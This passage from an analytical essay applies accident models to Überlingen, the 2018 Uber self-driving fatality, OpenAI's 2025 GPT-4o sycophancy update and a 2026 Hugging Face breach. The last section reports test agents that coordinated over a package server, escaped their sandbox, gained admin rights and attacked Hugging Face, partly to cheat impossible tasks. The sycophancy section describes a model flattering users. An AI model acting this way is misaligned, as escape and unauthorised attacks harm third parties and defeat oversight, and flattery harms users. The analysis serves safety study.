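A more basic objection is that the models rest on incompatible ideas of cause. A hole-based model explains accidents through failures, whereas STAMP can explain an accident in which nothing failed. Leveson and colleagues argue that models built on chains of failures cannot represent feedback or indirect effects. If so, labelling the links of a chain with STAMP's terms does not make it a STAMP analysis.

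At Überlingen, TCAS gave the two aircraft compatible orders, and the air traffic controller's order might well have separated them if the Boeing had stayed level. The danger arose because TCAS and the controller both gave orders, and neither had information about the other's. STAMP's list of flaws includes poor coordination between controllers, but Harris and Li never apply it to this conflict in their discussion. HFACS-X has boxes for the failings of people and organisations, and control flaws appear only on the arrows between them. TCAS was neither a person nor an organisation and had not failed, so it had no box. The conflict appears instead as the captain's "decision error", with poor training as an underlying cause. A STAMP analyst would draw TCAS as a controller beside the air traffic controller in Zurich, and would then have to ask how each could get information about the other's orders.

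Defenders of hybrids can reply that the models serve different purposes. HFACS helps an airline count how often poor supervision appears in hundreds of accidents, STAMP helps explain how it did harm in one of them, and a simulation can help show how quickly supervision might get worse. People can use all three without settling what a cause is. Leveson herself presents STAMP as an extension of older models, and it treats component failure as one of several problems a control structure must handle.

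This reply is convincing as long as the analyst joins the models in the right order. A control structure can describe accidents with or without a failed part, while a list of failures can only describe those with one. It would therefore make more sense to draw the control structure first and then use HFACS to describe the people in it. Harris and Li did the reverse because they thought STAMP's account of human behaviour was not detailed enough, but HFACS could also supply that detail at the later stage.

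Drift and control models are easier to join because both draw on Rasmussen, but Vaughan's version of drift is difficult to include. Leveson and colleagues say her theory oversimplifies the engineering and offers little practical guidance, and their model reduces much of what she describes to a quantity called complacency. That is reasonable for studying how fast oversight fades, but less helpful for understanding why a particular engineer saw nothing unusual in a scorched O-ring.

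The simulated Authority judges proposed repairs without bias because its members are independent of the schedule. This conflicts with Vaughan's account, in which the engineers had accepted the damage through their own analysis as well as under pressure from the schedule. Independent engineers who had learned from the same flight history might therefore accept it too. Dulac and colleagues noticed a related weakness in the plan, since many of the engineers who would give the Authority information also worked for the projects it was supposed to judge. NASA could have tested the assumption of unbiased judgement by showing outside engineers the data on a familiar fault, leaving out the earlier decisions to accept it, and comparing their judgement with the Authority's.

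## The Uber test-car collision, 2018: eight methods on an automated system

At 21:58 on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the software's last decisions to a tenth of a second. Eight months before that report came out, Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, applied eight methods to the collision, using an early official summary and press reports. The methods' results can therefore be checked against facts that emerged later.

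### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (distance measurement by laser light). The system labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the label to predict where the object would go. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. The table shows how the system tracked Herzberg over time.

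| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Car continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
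| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The system never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not predict that her steady walk across the road would take her into the car's path. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

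### Why the car did not brake

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it waited one second before acting, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the wait began. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently.

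After the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision. Only 1.2 seconds remained, and at the permitted rate the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 metres per second squared. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres from her. Tempe police found that the Volvo could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted instantly. The collision was unavoidable at that point partly because of the limits Uber had chosen. Uber later removed the delay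 and let braking build up four times as fast.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. These figures are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo had an interest in the result. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for prioritizing braking commands, so the two systems could have been made compatible.

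### One operator instead of two

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to the NTSB, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its records showed she had not been using it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity, and named her inattention as the probable cause.

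Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record notable events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to one person. Needing only one person per car let it run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB found that the change removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do.

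Uber had a camera facing the operator but seldom checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash. The NTSB listed Uber's oversight of operators and its risk assessment among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

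### Eight methods and four sets of criteria

The RAC Foundation, a British transport research organisation, commissioned the comparison for a project on whether Britain should investigate road crashes as it does rail, air and sea accidents. Stanton included AcciMap, HFACS, STAMP's investigation method CAST, and a version of EAST called "Broken Links", which looks for failures in networks of tasks, people and information. He also used fault tree analysis and three methods that work as follows:

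- **Bow-Tie** puts a hazardous event in the centre of a diagram, with its causes and preventive barriers on the left and its consequences and recovery measures on the right.
- **STEP** (Sequential Timed Event Plotting) gives each person or object its own row on a timeline.
- **FRAM** (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), developed by Erik Hollnagel, maps the functions a system performs and examines how ordinary variations in them can combine to cause harm.

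Stanton, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker, all human factors specialists, judged the methods against four sets of criteria. The systemic criteria were the six levels of an AcciMap, from government down to equipment. The theoretical criteria were seven principles from Rasmussen: accidents involve several contributory factors, several actors, interactions between factors, poor integration between levels, poor communication and feedback, migration from safe to unsafe performance, and triggering events.

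The methodological criteria covered complexity, evidence of reliability and validity, reliance on subject experts, how easily a reader can trace influences, suitability for road accidents, and whether the method has built-in categories. The practical criteria were ease of use and interpretation, the time, training and tools needed, and evidence of practical impact. The counts in the table come from *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, the journal version by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues. The other columns show a selection of the ratings.

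| Method | Levels covered, of 6 | Principles covered, of 7 | Evidence of reliability and validity | Suitability for road accidents | Ease of use | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 6 | 6 | Medium | High | High | Low |
| Bow-Tie | 3 | 4 | Not rated | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| EAST | 5 | 5 | Not rated | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Fault tree | 4 | 5 | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
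| FRAM | 4 | 3 | Not rated | Low | Low | High |
| HFACS | 4 | 5 | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| STAMP-CAST | 6 | 5 | Not rated | High | Low | High |
| STEP | 4 | 5 | Not rated | High | High | Medium |

Stanton and colleagues recommended using AcciMap with an Actor Map, which lists the actors that could have influenced the collision. The analyst goes through the list and asks what each actor did or failed to do. The Actor Map for Tempe had 19 actors, ranging from the International Organization for Standardization to the bicycle. The researchers used it to build an AcciMap of 39 decisions, actions and events, and drew 21 possible recommendations from that.

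AcciMap did best on both the theoretical and the practical criteria, though it tied with STAMP-CAST on levels and with fault trees on methodology. If investigators used a shared set of categories, they could also combine the maps from many collisions and see which actors and events recur. That would be useful in Britain, where about 1,700 people die on the roads each year, too many deaths to analyse each in depth.

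### What the ratings rest on

Three experts made the ratings, and two of the four sets of criteria favoured AcciMap from the start because Rasmussen devised the method, its six levels and the ideas behind the seven principles. Stanton and colleagues concede that AcciMap's good score on the principles is unsurprising. They also call reliability and validity arguably the most important methodological criteria, and the experts rated the fault tree higher than AcciMap on those two. Giving them more weight would have broken the tie in the fault tree's favour.

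Two earlier comparisons, one in defence and one in rail, do not support a claim that AcciMap is generally better, although Stanton and colleagues say that both also found it superior. The defence study, on the Black Hawk shootdown, favoured EAST, and the rail study, on Grayrigg, suggested different methods for different users.

Later evidence also weakens the recommendation. The 2019 comparison did not rate STAMP-CAST for reliability, but the 2023 reliability experiment tested it on this same collision and found more agreement than with AcciMap. The experiment's set-up probably favoured STAMP-CAST, so the result does not settle which method is better.

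A more basic problem is that none of the criteria covers how well a method represents software that makes decisions. Stanton and colleagues chose this collision because they wanted a method that would work for both automated and ordinary cars, and they considered it very similar to a conventional collision with a pedestrian. The impact was similar, but investigators of this crash also had to ask how the software classified the pedestrian and why it discarded her earlier positions.

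### Two findings in three outputs

The table compares how three of Stanton's analyses treated two of the NTSB's findings.

| Finding | AcciMap | HFACS | STAMP-CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-second braking delay | Absent. The computer decides that emergency braking is needed, but the disabled Volvo system cannot respond | Absent. The disabled Volvo system is a precondition, under "technological environment" | Absent. The disabled Volvo system is a missing control action |
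| Single operator | A box for eight-hour shifts with one driver | "Overtasking of driver", under inadequate supervision | Absent. The analysis criticises training and procedures for not preventing phone use |

All three missed the delay because Stanton's account treated two braking systems as one. In that account, Uber's computer requested the Volvo's emergency braking, which engineers had disabled to avoid an erratic ride. According to the NTSB's final report, Uber's software delayed its own braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, and the Volvo's system was off because of the radar and brake conflicts. Stanton's recommendation to leave the car's safety systems intact would therefore have restored the Volvo's braking but not removed Uber's delay.

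The version of STAMP-CAST that Stanton used covered the delay, listing "time lag" among its control flaws. An analyst with access to Uber's engineers could have asked how long each command took. Stanton had only published information, and he expected later details to make little difference to the comparison of methods. That may be true of ratings such as ease of use, but it is less true of the outputs, because new facts could show whether a method had led analysts to the right questions.

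AcciMap and HFACS did better than STAMP-CAST on Uber's decision to use a single operator, which the STAMP-CAST analysis omitted. STAMP could easily have included it, since Uber controlled how many people sat in the car and such decisions belong in a control structure. The omission is more a fault of this analysis than of the model. The fault tree explained the operator's behaviour most fully, linking phone use to long repetitive shifts, working alone and complacency about the automation. None of the outputs recorded that Uber had recently removed a second person from the car, the change an analyst looking for drift would most want to know about.

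The final report also contradicts some of what the outputs included. In Stanton's STAMP-CAST analysis, the failures mainly concerned control rather than feedback, but Uber rarely looked at the recordings from the camera on its operators, which was a feedback failure. The Bow-Tie diagram listed an "unlit street" as a threat, and one of the recommendations was to improve the lighting. The NTSB found that five of the six nearby street lights were working and lit Herzberg's path well enough for the operator to see her.

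### When software does the seeing

A hole-based model seems to suit the collision well, because three defences failed: Uber's braking, the Volvo's braking and the operator. The software's wrong labels are harder to categorise. HFACS lists "misclassification of obstacle" beside the disabled Volvo system, as if both were faults that somebody could repair. But developers usually train this kind of software on examples instead of writing a rule for every object, and some wrong labels are inevitable even when it works as intended. More training may make them rarer, but an engineer cannot eliminate them by repairing a part.

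It is more useful to look for a hole in the rules that handled the labels. Uber's engineers could have assumed that labels would sometimes be wrong and kept each object's history when its label changed. They did this after the crash, and also had the software treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible path for a pedestrian. In Uber's simulation, the revised software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself on a case it already knew, so the result does not show how the software would handle another pedestrian behaving unusually.

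The defences were not independent, either. An operator who watches a car drive well for hours has less reason to expect trouble, so good automation can weaken the human safeguard. Uber's software also held back its braking on the assumption that the operator was ready to take over. A second operator might have helped. If two people each looked away 34% of the time, independently, both would be looking away at once about 12% of the time. They might do better than that, because each could notice the other using a phone, or worse, if each relied on the other to watch.

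A drift-based model can explain how attention declines without anyone deciding to accept more risk. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. On the previous loop that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and nothing had happened. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. But to show that her attention had declined over months, an investigator would need to compare recordings of her earlier trips. The cut from two operators to one is better evidence of a shrinking safety margin, because the date of the change is known and Uber gave reasons for it.

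About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. She could respond to a warning, but this evidence suggests she needed it several seconds before the danger. The alert for Herzberg came 0.2 seconds before impact. Even if it had sounded when the software recognised the emergency, she would have had only 1.2 seconds.

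A control-based analyst would draw the software and the operator as two controllers of the same brakes and examine what information each had about the other. Both had too little, as did the collision-avoidance system and the air traffic controller at Überlingen. The operator did not know that the software had begun a one-second wait, and the software did not use the camera that was recording her. The constraint would be that the car must not hit any object it has detected, however the object is labelled. An occasional wrong label would then be an expected disturbance that the rest of the control loop has to handle.

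The same analyst would trace the feedback from the operators to the engineers. Uber's training included motorised dummies that moved into the road away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road. The operators' trainers evidently expected jaywalkers, but the software's designers had made no allowance for them. An investigator would want to know whether operators had recorded these encounters on their tablets and who had read the records.

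When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited the speed to 25 mph. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber could also use those reports to check whether operators were looking away more often as the months passed. The cameras would not detect an operator who watched the road while thinking about something else, so Uber would also need to test how quickly operators reacted, for example with staged hazards on a closed course.

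## The GPT-4o sycophancy update, 2025: a fault that release checks did not stop

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company had tested it through evaluations, expert testing and a trial with users, and some testers had felt uneasy about it. Nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI. The Swiss Cheese, control-based and drift-based readings below are interpretations of the company's accounts, not published analyses.

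### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

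OpenAI gave a brief explanation on 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

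Like BP's report on the *Deepwater Horizon*, both accounts come from a company explaining its own accident. They describe the decision to release the update frankly, but neither names the people who made that decision, gives the results of the user trial, or includes a measurement of how agreeable the model became.

### Changes that looked good separately

OpenAI updates a model in two stages. It first trains the model to imitate good responses written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses, several reward signals score each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

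The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can reply honestly or flatter the user. The primary signal gives the honest reply 8 points and the flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 6 and 9. If the primary signal makes up 75% of the total score, the honest reply wins by 7.5 to 6.75. At 60% the two replies tie, and below that training favours flattery.

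Suppose three changes each take 6 percentage points from the primary signal's share. Any one of them leaves it at 69%, and any two leave it at 63%, so honesty still wins. All three bring it down to 57%, and flattery wins. An engineer who tested the changes singly or in pairs would see nothing wrong. Removing any one of the three would fix the problem, so each passes the but-for test and none is the sole cause.

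In this example the changes add up until they cross a threshold. The real changes may have affected one another more directly. For instance, a model that remembers personal details might flatter more effectively. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Engineers could find out by retraining the model with one change left out at a time. For ten changes, that would take ten more versions, while testing every combination would take 1,024. Neither account reports such an experiment, and the company calls its explanation an "early assessment".

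The combination of changes may explain how the fault arose, but not why OpenAI released the update. The company tests small changes separately, then combines them and evaluates the combined model before launch. A test for sycophancy at that point could have caught the fault even if nobody understood which changes had produced it.

### The missing test

OpenAI describes four main kinds of check before a release. In an A/B test, a small group of users receives the new version so that the company can compare their reactions with those of other users.

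| Check | What it covered | What happened in April |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good, and none specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Expert testing | How the model felt in use | Some testers thought it slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide | Behaviour problems such as sycophancy were not grounds for blocking a release |
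| A/B test | Ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users who tried the model seemed to like it |

An analyst using the Swiss Cheese model would start with the lack of a sycophancy test, a latent condition that OpenAI had reason to know about. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process. The active failure was the decision to launch, in which OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' subjective doubts.

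This reading suggests an obvious repair, adding sycophancy evaluations to the release process, which OpenAI has begun to do. It also shows that one check partly worked, since expert testers noticed something that the measurements had missed, although they were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. Their doubts could have prompted a closer look, but the company treated them as a reason for or against launching, and they were too vague to outweigh the numbers.

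The table makes the checks look more independent than they were. The update had learned partly from thumbs-up ratings, and the A/B test used such ratings as one measure of its success. If people tend to reward agreement, the same bias distorts both the training and the test. This is a common-cause failure, as when several alarms share one power supply. A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would only have measured the same preference more precisely.

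### Approval as feedback

A control-based analyst would begin with the constraint that ChatGPT must not please users at the expense of their interests. OpenAI had two ways to enforce it. Reward signals adjusted the model automatically during training, and people then reviewed the result and decided whether to launch it. User approval served as feedback for both, so a mistake in training was likely to look like a success to the reviewers.

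Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them, so that responses look better without being better. On this view, the users' ratings were an inaccurate measure of quality. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but the people deciding on the launch took it as evidence that the answer had been good for the user, so their process model of the update was wrong.

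The timing of the feedback made this worse, because a user can rate an answer within seconds, while a habit of relying on ChatGPT for emotional support may take weeks to do harm. A user whose anger the model has just encouraged may also be among the most satisfied. Dekker's airline had a similar problem with its early arrivals.

The control-based model is more useful than the Swiss Cheese model for judging the repairs. In its first account, OpenAI said it planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would help with users who soon tire of flattery, but not with those who continue to enjoy being told they are right. In its second account, OpenAI announced an optional early testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback. These volunteers could describe problems in words, which is more informative than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, but they may differ from the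 people most likely to be harmed.

Two other changes deal with the problem more directly. A sycophancy evaluation can test whether the model agrees with a false statement or a reckless plan, regardless of whether agreeing would please a user. OpenAI also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, on the basis of testers' judgement if necessary, even when the A/B results look good. This commitment gives the independent feedback some authority, but the company's published description of its process can't show whether OpenAI would keep it when a launch is commercially important.

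The control structure also covers the period after release. Monitoring revealed the fault within about two days, and engineers could restore the old model for everybody in about one more day. Few of the organisations in the earlier cases could reverse a bad decision so quickly. However, the company expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so users had less reason to suspect that a change in ChatGPT's manner came from the software.

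### Had earlier warnings lost their weight?

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. A drift-based analyst would ask whether testers had raised doubts about updates before the April one, whether the company had launched those updates anyway, and whether the lack of serious trouble had made later doubts easier to dismiss. That pattern would resemble the way NASA's engineers came to accept damaged O-rings.

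OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence of drift. They describe how the company treated the testers' doubts in April 2025 but not how it had treated such doubts before. The company's promise to value such testing more shows that it thought it had given the testers too little weight, not that it had once given them more. The long discussion of sycophancy inside the company is ambiguous too, because staff may have grown used to the risk or may have been slow to build a test for it.

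To establish drift, an investigator would need the testers' comments on each update, the launch decisions and the reasons for them, and a record of any problems that followed. The share of each model's training reward that came from user approval would be just as useful. OpenAI first described user ratings as a normal part of training but later described the April signal as an addition, so it is unclear how much more it had come to rely on ratings. Even complete records would cover only five updates, which is few for identifying a trend.

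There is better evidence that the risk changed around the release process. OpenAI says people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Flattery can do more harm there than in coding, where it wastes time, because a user praised for stopping a medicine could end up in hospital. The same tests therefore covered less of the danger than before. In Rasmussen's terms, the boundary of acceptable performance had moved, and Leveson would call this asynchronous evolution. OpenAI gives no figures for the shift, so its size and timing are unknown.

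Even if a company has found no decline in its standards, it could therefore regularly sample what people use its model for, with suitable privacy protection, and compare the results with what its evaluations cover. If personal advice grew from 2% of conversations to 10% while the number of tests on it stayed the same, the company would have a reason to act before the next update.

### Hazard analysis for AI

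Leveson's STPA could have raised some of these questions before the release. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that efforts to anticipate harm from machine learning have mostly been ad hoc and focused on the model itself, and that they tend to overlook other controls, such as human oversight, the user interface and monitoring for trends. It also notes that researchers have recently turned to established hazard-analysis methods, including STPA. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI developers publish their hazard-analysis method and, if they have none, try STPA on a small scale.

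The next table applies STPA's four kinds of unsafe control to the release of a chatbot update. It is an illustration written with hindsight, and an analyst working before the release would have had many more possibilities to consider.

| Unsafe control | Possible reason | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Managers approve an update that is too agreeable | Their evidence on behaviour comes mainly from users' approval | Include a measure of sycophancy that does not depend on approval |
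| Nobody halts a release that worries testers | Testers can comment but cannot block it | Investigate each concern with a specific test before launch |
| Engineers withdraw a harmful update too late | Nobody has agreed what would justify a withdrawal | Set the conditions for a withdrawal before launch |
| Staff stop monitoring too soon | Complaints fall before slower harms appear | Continue checking a sample of conversations for several weeks |

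Most of these controls involve people and procedures, and the model is the process under control. In other uses the model would be the controller, for example when it decides which messages to delete or which tool to run. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) emphasise this double role in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They examined each part of a simple control loop, including the controller, its process model, the controlled process, the sensors and the delays, and asked how the characteristics of AI could cause that part to go wrong. From this they produced a set of questions for people who run systems containing AI. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

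Barrett and colleagues chose STAMP because it already treats accidents as a loss of control. In STAMP, that phrase covers any case where a system leaves its safety constraints, which is broader than its usual meaning in AI safety. By that definition, OpenAI briefly lost control of GPT-4o's behaviour. The International AI Safety Report, which they quote, reserves the term for AI that operates outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The April update fell far short of that, since engineers could replace the model at any time. A framework that covers both meanings can help people see what minor and catastrophic cases have in common, provided they specify which meaning they are using.

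Its present scope only partly fits the GPT-4o case. Barrett and colleagues considered systems in operation, so their questions would apply to the monitoring and the withdrawal, but the fault came from training and passed a review before launch. They also left out more complicated arrangements, such as several AI agents acting together, systems that modify themselves, and controllers made up of both people and AI. Their example shows how to use the questions, but not that analysts who use them find more hazards than analysts who don't.

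### Does STAMP carry over to trained models?

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that AI is too new for existing safety science. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's performance. They argue that good scores, even for fairness or safety, describe a component and cannot establish that the whole system is safe. The April update is consistent with this argument because it was released with a fault despite favourable evaluations, although a better evaluation of the same component might have stopped the release.

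One of their examples is closer to the OpenAI case than any of the industrial accidents. A model in the United States used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure concealed it. OpenAI's staff had likewise discussed sycophancy and then relied on a measure that could reward it. Both cases support the view that control-based questions about feedback apply to AI much as they do to a refinery.

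Kroll and colleagues also place the Swiss Cheese model among older models that assume failure is random. This is unfair to Reason, because his account includes latent conditions, but it is a reasonable warning against counting an A/B test and a reward signal as two separate defences when both depend on the same ratings.

A more specific doubt is that an analyst can't simply ask whether a system worked as specified when its behaviour comes from training data and rewards. The computer at the English chemical reactor did exactly what its programmers had specified, but nobody writes such complete instructions for a language model. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, while the combined reward signals seem to have encouraged it, so the model violated the document by behaving in ways that training had rewarded.

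STAMP works better here than a method that looks for failed components, because it starts from the safety constraint. That constraint was violated whichever specification the analyst chooses, and the conflict between the document and the rewards becomes one of the findings. STAMP has also always included people, and procedures don't fully determine how people behave.

Stating the constraint in a testable form is harder. An engineer can check whether liquid has reached the rim of a tank, but whether a model is too agreeable depends on the conversation, because the same comforting words may help a grieving person and harm someone planning something dangerous. Developers therefore have to choose a set of test conversations and an acceptable rate of bad replies. If 500 million people each asked for advice once a week and one reply in 1,000 was harmfully sycophantic, 500,000 people would receive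 one every week. Developers can use STPA's four questions to see that they need such a limit, but not to decide where to set it.

The process model is also hard to examine when the controller is a language model. An investigator can ask an air traffic controller what he believed about a helicopter, or read the temperature setting on a thermostat. Engineers can't reliably tell what a language model has learned about its users, and its own explanation may be wrong. This mattered little in April 2025, because the important mistakes were in what people at OpenAI believed about the model. It would matter much more for an AI system that made decisions without waiting for approval. Barrett and colleagues exclude alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend, from their framework. They also call it an open question whether the framework would work for AI at least as capable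 as people, and acknowledge that there can be no evidence yet.

On this evidence, STAMP applies well to the company that runs a trained model and less well to the model's internal workings. Developers could test the first part of that claim without much effort. Before an update, one team would list its hazards using STPA, another would use the company's usual method, and both would seal their lists. After several months and several updates, independent reviewers could compare the lists with the problems users had met, and count how many each team had predicted and how many false alarms it had raised.

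## The Hugging Face breach, 2026: many AI agents and delayed feedback

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Nobody told these agents to attack anyone, and OpenAI did not realise what they had done until a week after the attack ended. The main sources are OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

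*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compares this and related incidents with 11 families of theory, one of which includes the work of Reason, Turner, Rasmussen and Leveson. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe their study as a check on whether the theories plausibly fit, not a test of causes. The separate hole-based, control-based and drift-based readings below are interpretations.

### Who knew what, and when

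The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no direct internet access. To measure what the models could do, it left off the filters that stop its public models from carrying out cyberattacks. The agents could fetch software from a shared internal package server, and they used that server to make contact with each other and to get out of the sandbox.

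| Dates | What the agents did | What people knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left one another notes on the package server | OpenAI has reported no reaction |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | An alert led responders to the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
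| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server | Responders found the intrusion and rebuilt the server, and testing resumed |
| 8–10 July | Started a new board, reached the internet again and found exposed Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI has reported no alert |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access; OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the breach; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
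| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's network | An alert led OpenAI to stop the test and then to connect its agents with the breach |
| 21–25 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role, then stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and copied four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the agents had reached only five customer datasets, all apparently linked to ExploitGym or a similar test.

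OpenAI discovered its connection to the breach almost by accident. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its own alert came a day earlier, but that alert concerned OpenAI's network, and nobody linked it to Hugging Face until the two companies shared information.

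### A group that nobody set up

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that were on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had intended every agent to work alone.

The board began with one agent asking for help with a task it could not solve. Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the weakness they target can't be exploited. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents stuck on these tasks had a common interest in finding a way to cheat.

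The agents soon developed rules for working together. They announced a "hold" to tell others to leave something alone, and gave each other time to veto a plan. Two seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information that only the others could use.

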